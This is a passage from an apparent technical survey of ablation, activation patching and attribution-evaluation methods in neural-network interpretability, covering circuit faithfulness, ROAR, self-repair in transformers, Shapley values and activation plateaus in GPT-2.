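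### Ablating everything outside a circuit

Researchers often ablate many components at once to test a circuit, which is a small part of a network that they believe accounts for its behaviour on a task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. A common score for this is faithfulness,

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m_M − m_∅),

where m is the average margin by which the right answer beats the best wrong one. The subscripts stand for the circuit (C), the intact model (M) and a model with everything ablated (∅). A score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the model's average margin.

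Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any such test:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them, or whole paths
- what replacement value to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the original signal or restore it
- whether to act on the circuit or on everything else.

Seven earlier studies each used a different combination of methods, though some of the differences look minor. For example, a researcher can run the original prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's activations. Both tests measure whether the output resembles the full model's, but in the second, the restored signal can also travel through connections outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that existing faithfulness scores reflect researchers' choices of method as well as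 the circuits.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same circuits under three ablations in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, and their results show how much the replacement value alone can matter. In the docstring task, a small transformer predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. ACDC and EAP-IG are automated methods for finding circuits.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
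|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Docstring, found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, ACDC (129 connections) | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

Of the docstring circuits, the one found by hand has the highest score under mean ablation and the lowest under resample ablation.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. Under mean ablation, the hand-found IOI circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. GPT-2 small rarely fails at this task (225 times in one set of 26,000 prompts), so its failures barely affect the average margin. The average ablation effect had missed components that decide particular cases. In a separate test, restoring 63 of the ablated attention outputs, each from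 one head at one kind of token position, raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

These results partly support the worry about fitted constants. With optimal ablation, the hand-found circuit matched almost 100% of the model's correct answers but only 10.0% of its errors, as one would expect if the constants were tuned to the typical prompt. But the pattern is not general, since two of the three automatically found IOI circuits reproduced slightly more errors with optimal ablation than with mean ablation.

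### Unrealistic inputs

Accuracy may fall after an ablation because the model lost information it needed, or because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. For example, covering part of a photograph with a grey square hides some of the scene, but also adds a shape that the training images may not have contained.

Ablation can also create unrealistic inputs in tabular data. Programs often store a category such as occupation as a set of columns, with a 1 for the person's occupation and 0 for the others. Replacing these columns one at a time can produce a person with two occupations or none. In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) therefore replace the whole category with another valid one. They also suggest checks for tests that remove features in order of importance. One is to train a second model on shuffled labels, so that it can't learn anything useful.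 If the ablated model does worse than this one, they suspect that unrealistic inputs are partly responsible. Another is to add columns of random numbers to the data. Features that rank below these columns are probably unimportant, so researchers should not draw strong conclusions from the effect of removing them.

An unrealistic input does not always distort the result. Li and Janson note that nearly any change to a single internal component creates a combination of activations that the model would never produce. The result is not distorted if later layers respond to the new value as they did to the old one. A realistic replacement can still give the model wrong information, as in the cat and dog example, where the component's value came from a real picture.

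### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed a benchmark called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with unrealistic inputs. It tests attribution methods as follows:

1. Train a classifier and use the attribution method to score every pixel of every image.
2. In both the training and the test images, replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with a fixed value.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered training images.
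4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new classifier was trained on many images with missing pixels, so the unfamiliarity of such images should no longer reduce its accuracy. If accuracy still falls, the missing pixels must have held information about the class that the remaining ones could not replace. The benchmark gives a better score to methods that select pixels whose removal causes a larger fall.

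But the new classifier is a different model. As in the leave-one-covariate-out tests described earlier, it can replace a missing input with another that carries the same information, even if the original model depended entirely on the missing one. Hameed and colleagues note that retraining departs from the aim of explaining an existing model.

Researchers can also train the model from the start with random components set to zero, so that it learns to treat zero as "missing". Li and Janson expect this to make zero ablation more accurate, but also to change what it measures, because such training encourages the model to spread the same computation over many components.

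ROAR has a further weakness, which Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, demonstrated with two ways of removing pixels that ignore the model altogether. One removes pixels scattered at random, and the other removes a single random rectangle. These are the accuracies after retraining on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs:

| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
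|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

A rectangle appears to be a far better explanation than a set of scattered pixels, although neither contains any information about what the classifier uses. This is because a classifier can partly reconstruct an image from scattered pixels, but not from what remains when a whole region is missing.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps produced by real attribution methods. Blurring cannot add information about the model, because the procedure uses only the map, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets. It also improved the score on ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such problems, in 78 of 81. Some of the differences were small, and the comparisons overlap because they reuse the same datasets and methods. A blurred map is not necessarily a worse explanation, since gradients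 are noisy and averaging neighbouring pixels might make the relevant region easier to find. But the benchmark can't separate that benefit from a bias toward large, connected patches. Song and colleagues recommend not treating a better score as sufficient evidence that a map contains more information about the model.

### Using ablation to judge other scores

ROAR is one of several tests that use removal to grade attribution methods. Others leave the model unchanged. Ancona and colleagues call a set of scores R₁ to R_N "Sensitivity-n" if, for every set S of n inputs,

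Σ_{i in S} Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with every input in S set to 0).

One-at-a-time occlusion with a baseline of 0 satisfies this for n = 1 by definition. Integrated gradients with the same baseline satisfy it when n is the total number of inputs, because they are complete. In the experiments with random sets of features described earlier, Ancona and colleagues measured how closely methods satisfy it for other values of n.

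Which scoring method works better can depend on how many inputs are removed. In one test, pixels were removed from a picture of a handwritten zero, starting with the highest-scoring. Removing them in the order given by occlusion changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the order given by integrated gradients had the larger effect.

Yeh and colleagues generalise this test to any kind of perturbation. If I is the list of amounts subtracted from the inputs and Φ is the list of scores, their infidelity is

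E[(IᵀΦ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where IᵀΦ means multiplying each change by the score of its input and adding up the results. The average is over whichever perturbations the researcher chooses. Infidelity is low if the scores accurately predict how those perturbations change the output. The scores here are per unit of input.

In the earlier example of f(x) = x² at x = 3, the gradient is 6, but replacing x with 0 changes the output by 9, or an average of 3 per unit of x.

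| Score | Infidelity when x falls by 0.1 | Infidelity when 0 replaces x |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (gradient) | 0.0001 | 81 |
| 3 (occlusion, per unit) | 0.0841 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues give a general proof that each method does best on the test that resembles it. If the test makes tiny changes to one input at a time, the scores with the lowest infidelity approach the gradient. If it replaces one input at a time with 0, the lowest-infidelity scores multiplied by the inputs are the occlusion scores. If it replaces random groups of inputs with 0, and the groups are chosen with suitable probabilities, the lowest-infidelity scores multiplied by the inputs are the Shapley values.

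Using such a test to compare methods is circular unless there is an independent reason for choosing the perturbation. The loan-default experiment discussed earlier had this problem, since the winning scores and the removal both used the features' means. For images, Yeh and colleagues propose removing square patches instead of scattered pixels, because the pixels around a scattered pixel reveal most of what it showed. Hameed and colleagues compute the scores with one set of baselines and vary the replacements used to test them. This makes it easier to notice when a method does well only because its baseline matches the replacement, but every replacement still favours some methods over others.

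### A network with known relevant inputs

A model whose relevant inputs are known in advance would help, but training a network on artificial data does not guarantee one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects at both the centre and the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data while ignoring the objects at the centre.

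Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand. The network takes images of coloured patches on a uniform dark grey background and counts the pixels of each colour to find the most common one. Every pixel in a patch counts equally, and the background doesn't count. To imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar data, they added channels that respond to any other colour and interfere with the count.

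Researchers compared attribution maps with the pixels that a counting network actually uses. A method passed if its F₁ score, which combines how many of the relevant pixels it finds with how few irrelevant ones it includes, reached 0.5. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline, a common default, but passed when the baseline was the background colour, even though the two colours differ by only 20 of 255 brightness levels. This is probably because black is not among the network's usual input colours, so turning a background pixel black disrupts the count and makes the pixel look important.

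The background colour is the right baseline here because Zhang and colleagues designed it to have no effect. They also define a pixel's relevance by the effect of adding it to the background or removing it, so the ground truth depends on a comparison. A trained network may have no such neutral value. The test can show that a method fails on a simple network, but passing it does not mean the method will work on other networks.

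The same network made it possible to grade the grading methods. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by how well they found the relevant pixels, then ranked them again with three tests based on perturbation. Deletion removes pixels in order of their scores, insertion adds them in that order, and the third test is Sensitivity-n. The table gives the correlation between each test's ranking and the true one:

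| Test | Unfamiliar colours ignored | Unfamiliar colours disturb the count |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three tests became less accurate when unfamiliar colours affected the output, and the insertion ranking became almost unrelated to the true one. None of the tests reproduced the true ranking exactly, even when the network ignored these colours.

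## Redundant and interacting inputs

Removing one input at a time measures what that input adds while all the others are present. If the inputs act independently, these separate effects add up to the effect of removing them all together. Otherwise the sum can be smaller or larger than that combined effect, and removing an input that helps produce the output can leave the output unchanged.

### Three small functions

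Take a baseline of 0 and consider the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

at (1, 1). It behaves like a logical "or", since the output is 1 as long as either input is 1. Both slopes are therefore 0, and so is the effect of removing either input alone. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

The product x₁x₂ behaves like a logical AND. At (1, 1), removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so each has an ablation effect of 1. These effects add up to 2, although removing both inputs lowers the output by only 1.

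At (1, 0.9), the function max(x₁, x₂) has a slope of 1 with respect to x₁, because the output equals x₁ as long as x₁ stays above 0.9. Yet removing x₁ lowers the output by only 0.1, because the output then equals x₂. As a backup, x₂ has a slope and an ablation effect of 0 while x₁ is in place, but removing it after x₁ lowers the output by 0.9.

| Function | Slopes for x₁ and x₂ | Effect of removing x₁ alone, x₂ alone | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
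|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or", at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 | +1 |
| "And", at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Maximum, at (1, 0.9) | 1 and 0 | 0.1 and 0 | 1 | +0.9 |

The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. In these examples, it is positive when one input can substitute for the other and negative when both are required.

Philosophers of causation have long discussed similar cases. Two fires that would each have destroyed a house overdetermine its destruction, since removing only one of them would not have saved the house. A hospital's generator is a backup cause of the light in its wards. It does nothing while the mains supply works, but it takes over when the mains is cut. Cutting the mains therefore hardly affects the lights, even though the mains was powering them. In the "or" function, each input has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because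 one other change is needed before the output depends on that input alone.

Changing the context can also reveal the hidden influence. For example, removing x₁ from the "or" function at (1, 0) changes the output by 1. If the inputs were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, each would have a total Sobol index of 2/3.

### Direct and total effects

The maximum can be rewritten as a tiny network, since

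max(a, 0.9) = a + ReLU(0.9 − a).

Component A adds a = 1 to the output. A later component, B, reads a and adds whatever is missing below 0.9, which is normally nothing. Removing A then has three effects:

- The direct effect is the loss through A's own path to the output, with B held at its original value. It is 1.
- The indirect effect runs through B, which now adds 0.9. It is −0.9, since it reduces the loss.
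- The total effect lets everything respond. It is 0.1.

Ablation normally measures the total effect, because later layers recompute their values after the change. In this network, A supplies the entire output but has a total effect of only 0.1.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Their prompts were unfinished factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For the direct effect, they took the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream and calculated how much it contributes to the logit of the model's most likely next token. For the total effect, they used resample ablation with values from 15 other prompts.

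For most prompts and layers, the direct effect of ablating a layer was larger than the total effect. This was unexpected, because ablation should remove the layer's own contribution and also disrupt the later layers that use it, making the total effect at least as large as the direct one. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers.

In one of their examples, when they ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. The model made up for only part of its loss. They named this the "Hydra effect", after the monster that grows new heads. The model had trained without dropout, a method that disables random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any of them, so dropout can't explain the effect.

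Some later MLPs contributed to the repair in a different way. They normally lowered the logit of the likely token, but lowered it less once the attention layer stopped raising it.

### Backups and counterweights

Researchers now call such compensation self-repair. The best-known case is the IOI task described earlier, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right person's name. Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the model's margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing these backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

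A single ablation does not reveal what kind of compensation took place. In the network above, B switches on only when a falls below 0.9. Suppose that B instead always added 0.9(1 − a), responding in proportion to any change in A:

| Value of a | Output if B switches on below 0.9 | Output if B responds in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0 (A removed) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

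The two networks' outputs match both before and after the ablation. They differ at intermediate values of a, and their slopes at a = 1 differ by a factor of ten because the proportional B already counteracts a small change.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is generally of the proportional kind. They asked four chat models whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their values on one statement towards their values on a paired statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much each of 81 directions later in the network supported the verdict.

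For 68 of the 81 directions, support changed linearly with the main signal, with a slope reliably different from zero. As the signal weakened, 52 of these gave more support, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. The other 16 gave less. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the support at two intermediate settings with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

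This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those components within the range that the neurons normally cover. Beyond that range, the response levelled off. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers selected directions associated with words for truth and falsity. They also accept that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line. A proportional response does not rule out Gong and colleagues' description of the backups as dormant, since B in the example responds proportionally but adds nothing until a changes.

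In another model, the two forms of compensation seem to occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving attention heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. The backup heads' response grew, while heads that normally suppress copying did so less and less, until almost no suppression was left by the tenth removal. A further test removed only the retrieval heads' direct contribution to later heads and left the later heads' other inputs unchanged. The backup heads then hardly responded, so they seem to depend on changes that reach them through other components.

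A component with a small ablation effect may therefore still have been active. Another component may have duplicated its contribution, or a later one may have replaced it after the ablation. The component may also have raised the output along one path and lowered it along another. Measuring the direct effect can help distinguish these cases from true inactivity, but a component with no direct effect may still pass on information that later layers use.

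Large single effects can also mislead, as in the "and" function. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. In four models, the effect of removing the five strongest heads plus the effect of removing the rest of a larger group was well over the effect of removing the whole group, so adding the two would have counted some of the same damage twice. In other models, the rest of the group compensated for losing the five heads, most strongly in GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large.

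### Gradients and redundant heads

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) tested how well gradients predict ablation effects when components overlap. Ye trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of 3 to 7 integers, then tested them on lists of 8 to 11. Each network had 20 components (16 attention heads and 4 MLPs). A component's gradient score was the size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights, adjusted for the number of weights. Its ablation score was the drop in accuracy under mean ablation.

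The rank correlation between the two scores averaged 0.72 on reversal and 0.27 on sorting. Zero ablation gave similar figures, 0.73 and 0.34. On sorting, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across training runs.

Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if its gradient ranks at least six places above its ablation effect, and a "Hidden Hero" if it ranks at least six places below. On the sorting task, the Bloats were mostly in the second layer and the Heroes in the last. Removing a single Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing a network's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points.

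Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but 14 is the ratio of the joint drop to the average single drop. If the components acted independently, the joint drop should equal the sum of the single drops. Ye doesn't state how many components were in the joint sets. An average of 3.5 heads per network met the definition of a Bloat, so if Ye removed all of them, the single drops would add up to about 11 points and the joint drop would be about four times as large.

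That is still a considerable interaction, but it was not present in every network. In one, the single drops averaged −0.5 points and the joint drop was 73 points, all of the network's accuracy. In another, the single drops averaged 9 points and the joint drop was 14, less than twice the single-drop average.

Ye also removed the two most extreme components of each kind:

| Task | Accuracy lost without two Heroes | Accuracy lost without two Bloats |
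|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 36.4 points | 10.1 points |
| Sorting | 13.9 points | 25.4 points |

The low-gradient Heroes mattered more on reversal, partly because Ye selected Heroes for having larger ablation effects than their gradients suggested. Removing the high-gradient Bloats did more damage on sorting, where the gradient had seemed least reliable. This partly supports the gradient ranking, which gave high scores to heads whose importance single ablations had missed. The results varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points for the Bloats on sorting.

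Removing several Bloats together can cause a large drop in accuracy even if they don't compensate for one another, as Ye proposes they do. Suppose that three heads each add 1 to the score of the right answer, whether or not the others are present, and the best wrong answer scores 1.5. Removing one head leaves a score of 2 and the answer is still right, while removing two leaves a score of 1 and the answer is wrong. Removing any one head would therefore change the loss but not the accuracy. Since Ye's gradients concern the loss and the ablations concern accuracy, some of the disagreement between them may come from this difference in what they measure.

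The study is a single-author preprint on small networks, so it's uncertain whether large language models show the same pattern. Its gradients also differ from the input gradients discussed earlier, because they measure how the loss responds to small changes in a component's weights. An ablation changes the component's output instead.

### Removing a layer and retraining it

In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of removing a layer with how much its weights change when the model learns a new task. They included state-space models such as Mamba, which read text by updating a running state instead of using attention.

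Their ablation score is the rise in loss when the model skips a layer. Their training score is the size of the layer's update under LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The table gives the rank correlation between the two scores across a model's layers, averaged over tasks:

| Models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters | −0.74 to −0.06 (mean −0.39) |
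| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.07 |
| Four Mamba models | +0.22 to +0.28 |
| RWKV6-3B (recurrent) | +0.54 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | −0.02 |
| Zamba2-2.7B (part Mamba, part attention) | +0.05 |

In the smaller transformers, removing early layers did the most damage, while training changed the late layers most. Judging layers by ablation alone would therefore miss the ones that adapt most to a new task. The gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's weights correlated moderately with ablation effects in transformers (+0.47 on average) but negatively with the size of the update (−0.66). A large gradient therefore did not mean that training would change a layer's weights much.

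The negative correlation in transformers held in two checks. When Abbes and colleagues retrained 13 models using all the weights instead of LoRA, the correlation kept its sign in each one. When they left out the first layer, the mean for the eight smaller transformers changed only from −0.39 to −0.35. The result was less consistent when they compared matching parts of layers. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation was −0.07 for attention and +0.15 for MLPs.

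They also offer a theoretical explanation. Let δ be the share of ablation importance in the first half of the layers, plus the share of the training update in the second half, minus 1. A positive δ means that the two kinds of importance lean towards opposite ends of the network. The argument for a transformer with L layers assumes that:

- a small change in a layer's input changes what that layer adds by at most β times as much
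- the first layer adds at least κ times as much to the residual stream as any later layer
- the second half of the network has at least a share τ, more than half, of the gradient strength available for training, adjusted for curvature
- the first layer's contribution does not cancel out in its effect on the loss.

They then derive

δ ≥ τ − L(1 + β)ᴸ / [κ + L(1 + β)ᴸ].

This guarantees a positive δ only if κ is greater than L(1 + β)ᴸ(1 − τ)/τ. For 28 layers and τ = 0.8, κ would have to exceed about 100 if β = 0.1 and about 600,000 if β = 0.5. The proof also absorbs unspecified constants into κ, so the condition is hard to check in a real model.

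Even a positive δ does not determine the sign of the rank correlation, because the layers within each half can be in any order. To derive a negative correlation, Abbes and colleagues also assume that, with depth, ablation importance never rises and the training update never falls. The measured profiles fit these assumptions only roughly. The correlations in the table, which apply to the models tested, are therefore better evidence than the bound.

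### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out when activation patching and ablation lead to different conclusions. The theory assumes that a model's decision depends on the sign of a score, and that components make separate contributions to this score. If a component contributes c_A on input A and c_B on input B, then

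- patching its value from A into B changes B's score by c_A − c_B
- removing it from B changes B's score by −c_B.

Patching thus depends on the contrast between the inputs, and ablation on the component's level on one of them. Neither quantity limits the other.

If two identical components each contribute 1 on input A and −½ on input B, and nothing else affects the score, A scores 2 and B scores −1. Patching either component from A into B raises B's score to +½ and reverses the decision. Removing either one raises B's score only to −½, which leaves the decision unchanged. A researcher would therefore call each component decisive after patching alone, but dispensable after ablation alone. Khemais attributes the difference to redundancy, but the score is a plain sum, with no repair or interaction. The results differ because patching changes the component's contribution three times as much as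 ablation does.

Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. The network received key-value pairs, followed by a marker and another token, and had to return the right value. Depending on the marker, that token was either the key itself or a disguised key that the network had to translate first. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP reversed the answer in 85% of test pairs, but removing the corresponding directions from its weights still left the network correct on 57% of the inputs in the affected format.

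The "conditional collapse" of the title occurs when an ablation removes everything that distinguishes two inputs. Suppose input A scores 3 and input B scores −1, and both decisions are correct. One component contributes 2 to A and −2 to B, while everything else contributes 1 to both. Without that component, both inputs score 1, so the model still decides A correctly but gets B wrong. A test on inputs like A would show no change in the decision. Khemais proves that both scores move to their original average exactly when the removed contributions are equal and opposite and no other difference between the inputs remains.

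Trained networks met these conditions only loosely. A version of the theorem that allows for errors guaranteed a collapse in 10.0% of 4,680 tests, although the predicted collapse occurred in 44.5%. In one network, removing part of a single head made it fail on 93% of undisguised keys, while it still handled 96.3% of disguised ones. Removing part of the same layer's MLP as well restored its ability to handle undisguised keys, with 99.7% correct, but it then gave the predicted wrong answer on 97.7% of disguised ones. The larger ablation shifted both scores in the same direction by enough to reverse the decisions, so the reversal does not require self-repair.

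This evidence comes from small networks and a single author. Khemais also reports that a threshold for predicting when the theory would work fitted the first 14 ablations but failed on 9 of 39 when tested more widely.

### Joint ablation and Shapley values

The direct way to handle redundancy is to remove several components together, but it is hard to choose which ones. The 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small form 12,090 pairs and about 9 × 10⁴⁶ possible sets of any size. Testing every pair is feasible for a short list of prompts, but it would miss a group of three in which any one member is enough to preserve the output.

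Gong and colleagues narrow the search by starting from components that a researcher already considers important. They measure each remaining component's ablation effect twice, once with the important set present and once with it removed, and rank the components by how much the effect grows. In the maximum function, the effect of removing x₂ grows from 0 to 0.9 when x₁ is also removed, while the effect of removing an unused input stays at 0. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on those three could tell them apart.

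On the IOI task, their ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best score based on the intact model reached 66.5%. A gradient-based approximation, computed both with and without the three main heads, reached 93.8%, so most of the improvement came from also scoring heads with the main three removed, and little came from using ablation instead of gradients.

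The method needs two runs per candidate and two shared ones, or 284 runs per batch of prompts for the 141 remaining heads. But it depends on starting with the right set. When Gong and colleagues started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. Joint ablation also replaces more values at once, which can increase the spoofing described earlier.

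Shapley values avoid choosing a set, since they average over every order of adding the inputs. Integrated gradients, which follow a single path, cost much less. For the three functions, the two methods give:

| Function | Shapley values for x₁ and x₂ | Integrated gradients for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| "Or", at (1, 1) | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| "And", at (1, 1) | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Maximum, at (1, 0.9) | 0.55 and 0.45 | 1 and 0 |

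Both methods give credit to the redundant inputs in the "or" function, but only the Shapley value gives any to the backup, x₂. It is debatable whether x₂ should get credit, since it had no effect on the actual output. Its score of 0.45 indicates what it could do if x₁ were missing, but someone who wants to know what produced this particular output may prefer a score of 0.

Neither method distinguishes "or" from "and". An engineer simplifying a model can safely delete one of the inputs if the relation is "or", but neither if it is "and". To tell which case applies, the engineer needs the effects of ablating each input alone and both together.

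Computing exact Shapley values for 20 components takes about a million runs per prompt, one for each possible subset of the components. Researchers usually sample random orders instead. Sampling a hundred orders of GPT-2 small's 156 components would take about 15,600 runs per prompt, and halving the sampling error would take four times as many runs.

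## Size and direction of perturbations inside language models

An ablation replaces an activation with one chosen value. Researchers can also start from the original activation, move away from it gradually, and record when the output begins to change. This produces a curve instead of a single number:

1. Run the model on a prompt and save the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Call this activation a.
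2. Choose a direction d, which is a vector of length 1.
3. Replace a with a + sd, where s is the perturbation size.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and measure how far the output has moved.
5. Repeat with larger values of s, and plot response size against perturbation size.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 small on ten-token extracts of web text and perturbed the last token's activation near the start of the network. They measured the response mainly as the KL divergence between the next-token predictions with and without the perturbation.

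### Matching the size

In the loan formula, the ranking of income and bankruptcy depended on how much income the experimenter added. Directions are likewise comparable only at the same perturbation size, and even equal length does not make two changes fully equivalent. A typical activation in the early layers of GPT-2 small has length 56. Adding 40 units in the same direction lengthens it to 96 without turning it, while adding 40 units at right angles lengthens it to 69 and turns it by 36°. GPT-2's layers rescale their input to a standard length before using it, so the first change has almost no effect on the next layer.

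For this reason, researchers often rotate the activation instead of adding to it:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d⊥/‖d⊥‖,

where d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The length stays the same, and the angle α is the perturbation size. Rotating an activation of length 56 by 40° moves it 38 units.

Rotation also avoids a problem that Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) encountered with straight-line perturbations in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. Far along a line, the rescaled activation barely changes, so the layers add nearly the same vector at every point. Because of the rescaling, the output then changes by about the same amount as the input, regardless of what the layers have learned.

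### Activation plateaus

When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated real activations in random directions, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. The divergence rose immediately when they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau.

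Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, investigated which parts of GPT-2 Large produce plateaus. They took two prompts that differed only in the last token, moved gradually from one activation to the other, and recorded

‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖),

where x is the output and A and B are the outputs for the two prompts. If the network were linear, this would rise in a straight line from 0 to 1. For some pairs it nearly did. For others, the output stayed close to A, switched quickly to B and then stayed there.

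The switch became sharper the more layers lay between the perturbation and the measurement. A mild effect in each layer is enough to produce this. Suppose that each layer moves a point at position t, between 0 and 1, to 3t² − 2t³:

| Starting position | After one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.389 | 0.336 |
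| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.880 | 0.960 |

When Shinkle and Heimersheim held the MLPs' outputs constant along the path, the plateaus disappeared, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The MLPs' local sensitivity, measured from all their partial derivatives, peaked at the boundary between plateaus. A gradient taken at a real activation therefore describes an unusually flat part of the function.

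Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions*, found that these flat regions are much larger than the linear regions of a piecewise linear network. They also linked the flat regions to differences in meaning, which linear regions do not correspond to.

Finlayson and colleagues found similar structure in three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around a circle and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed. The output changed slowly near real activations and fastest about 90° away. Between two real activations there was usually a barrier, a stretch where the layers pushed nearby points apart. Pairs of artificial activations tended to share one flat region. In every model, a random real pair had a higher barrier than a random artificial pair at least 93.8% of the time. But the speed at a single activation did not distinguish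 real activations from artificial ones, which fits poorly with the GPT-2 result. The two studies used different models and measures, so it is hard to say why.

### A plateau made by the distance

Some of the flatness can come from the distance measure. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) perturbed GPT-2 small just before the matrix that turns the activation into logits. The softmax is almost the only nonlinearity after that point, yet KL divergence still gave a step-shaped curve.

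A model with two possible answers shows how this happens. Suppose that it starts with log-odds of 4, or a probability of 98.2%, and that the perturbation lowers the log-odds at a constant rate:

| Fall in log-odds | KL, original to altered (bits) | KL, altered to original (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.89 | 4.58 |
| 8 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| 12 | 11.20 | 5.79 |

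Both columns start flat, and the right one flattens again at the end. KL divergence is zero when the predictions match and cannot be negative, so for smooth changes its slope at the starting point is zero in every direction. Using that slope to measure local sensitivity would therefore always give zero.

Giglemiani and colleagues therefore used the Euclidean distance between activations after the final layer. This distance rose linearly at first, with a slope that varied from case to case, and then rose sharply. The sharp rise still appears with this measure, but "plateau" slightly overstates how flat the early part of the curve is.

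### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

The theory behind these experiments, superposition, holds that a network represents each concept by a direction, called a feature, and fits in more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. An active feature then produces small unwanted amounts of many others. A network that computes with such features has to suppress these amounts, which would explain the plateaus.

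The theory also predicts that some directions are more sensitive than others. A random push of length 10 in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions has a typical component of only 0.36 along any one feature, so a push directly along a feature should pass the suppression threshold at a much shorter length. Heimersheim and Mendel seemed to confirm this, using the direction from one real activation towards another as a stand-in for features. The output changed after a shorter push in these directions than in directions towards artificial activations.

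Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that comparison. They perturbed the input to layer 6 of GPT-2 small at every position in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, about 2 million tokens in all. The perturbation lengths ran from 0 to 101, and two real activations are about 82 apart on average. They averaged the KL divergence over all tokens for five kinds of direction:

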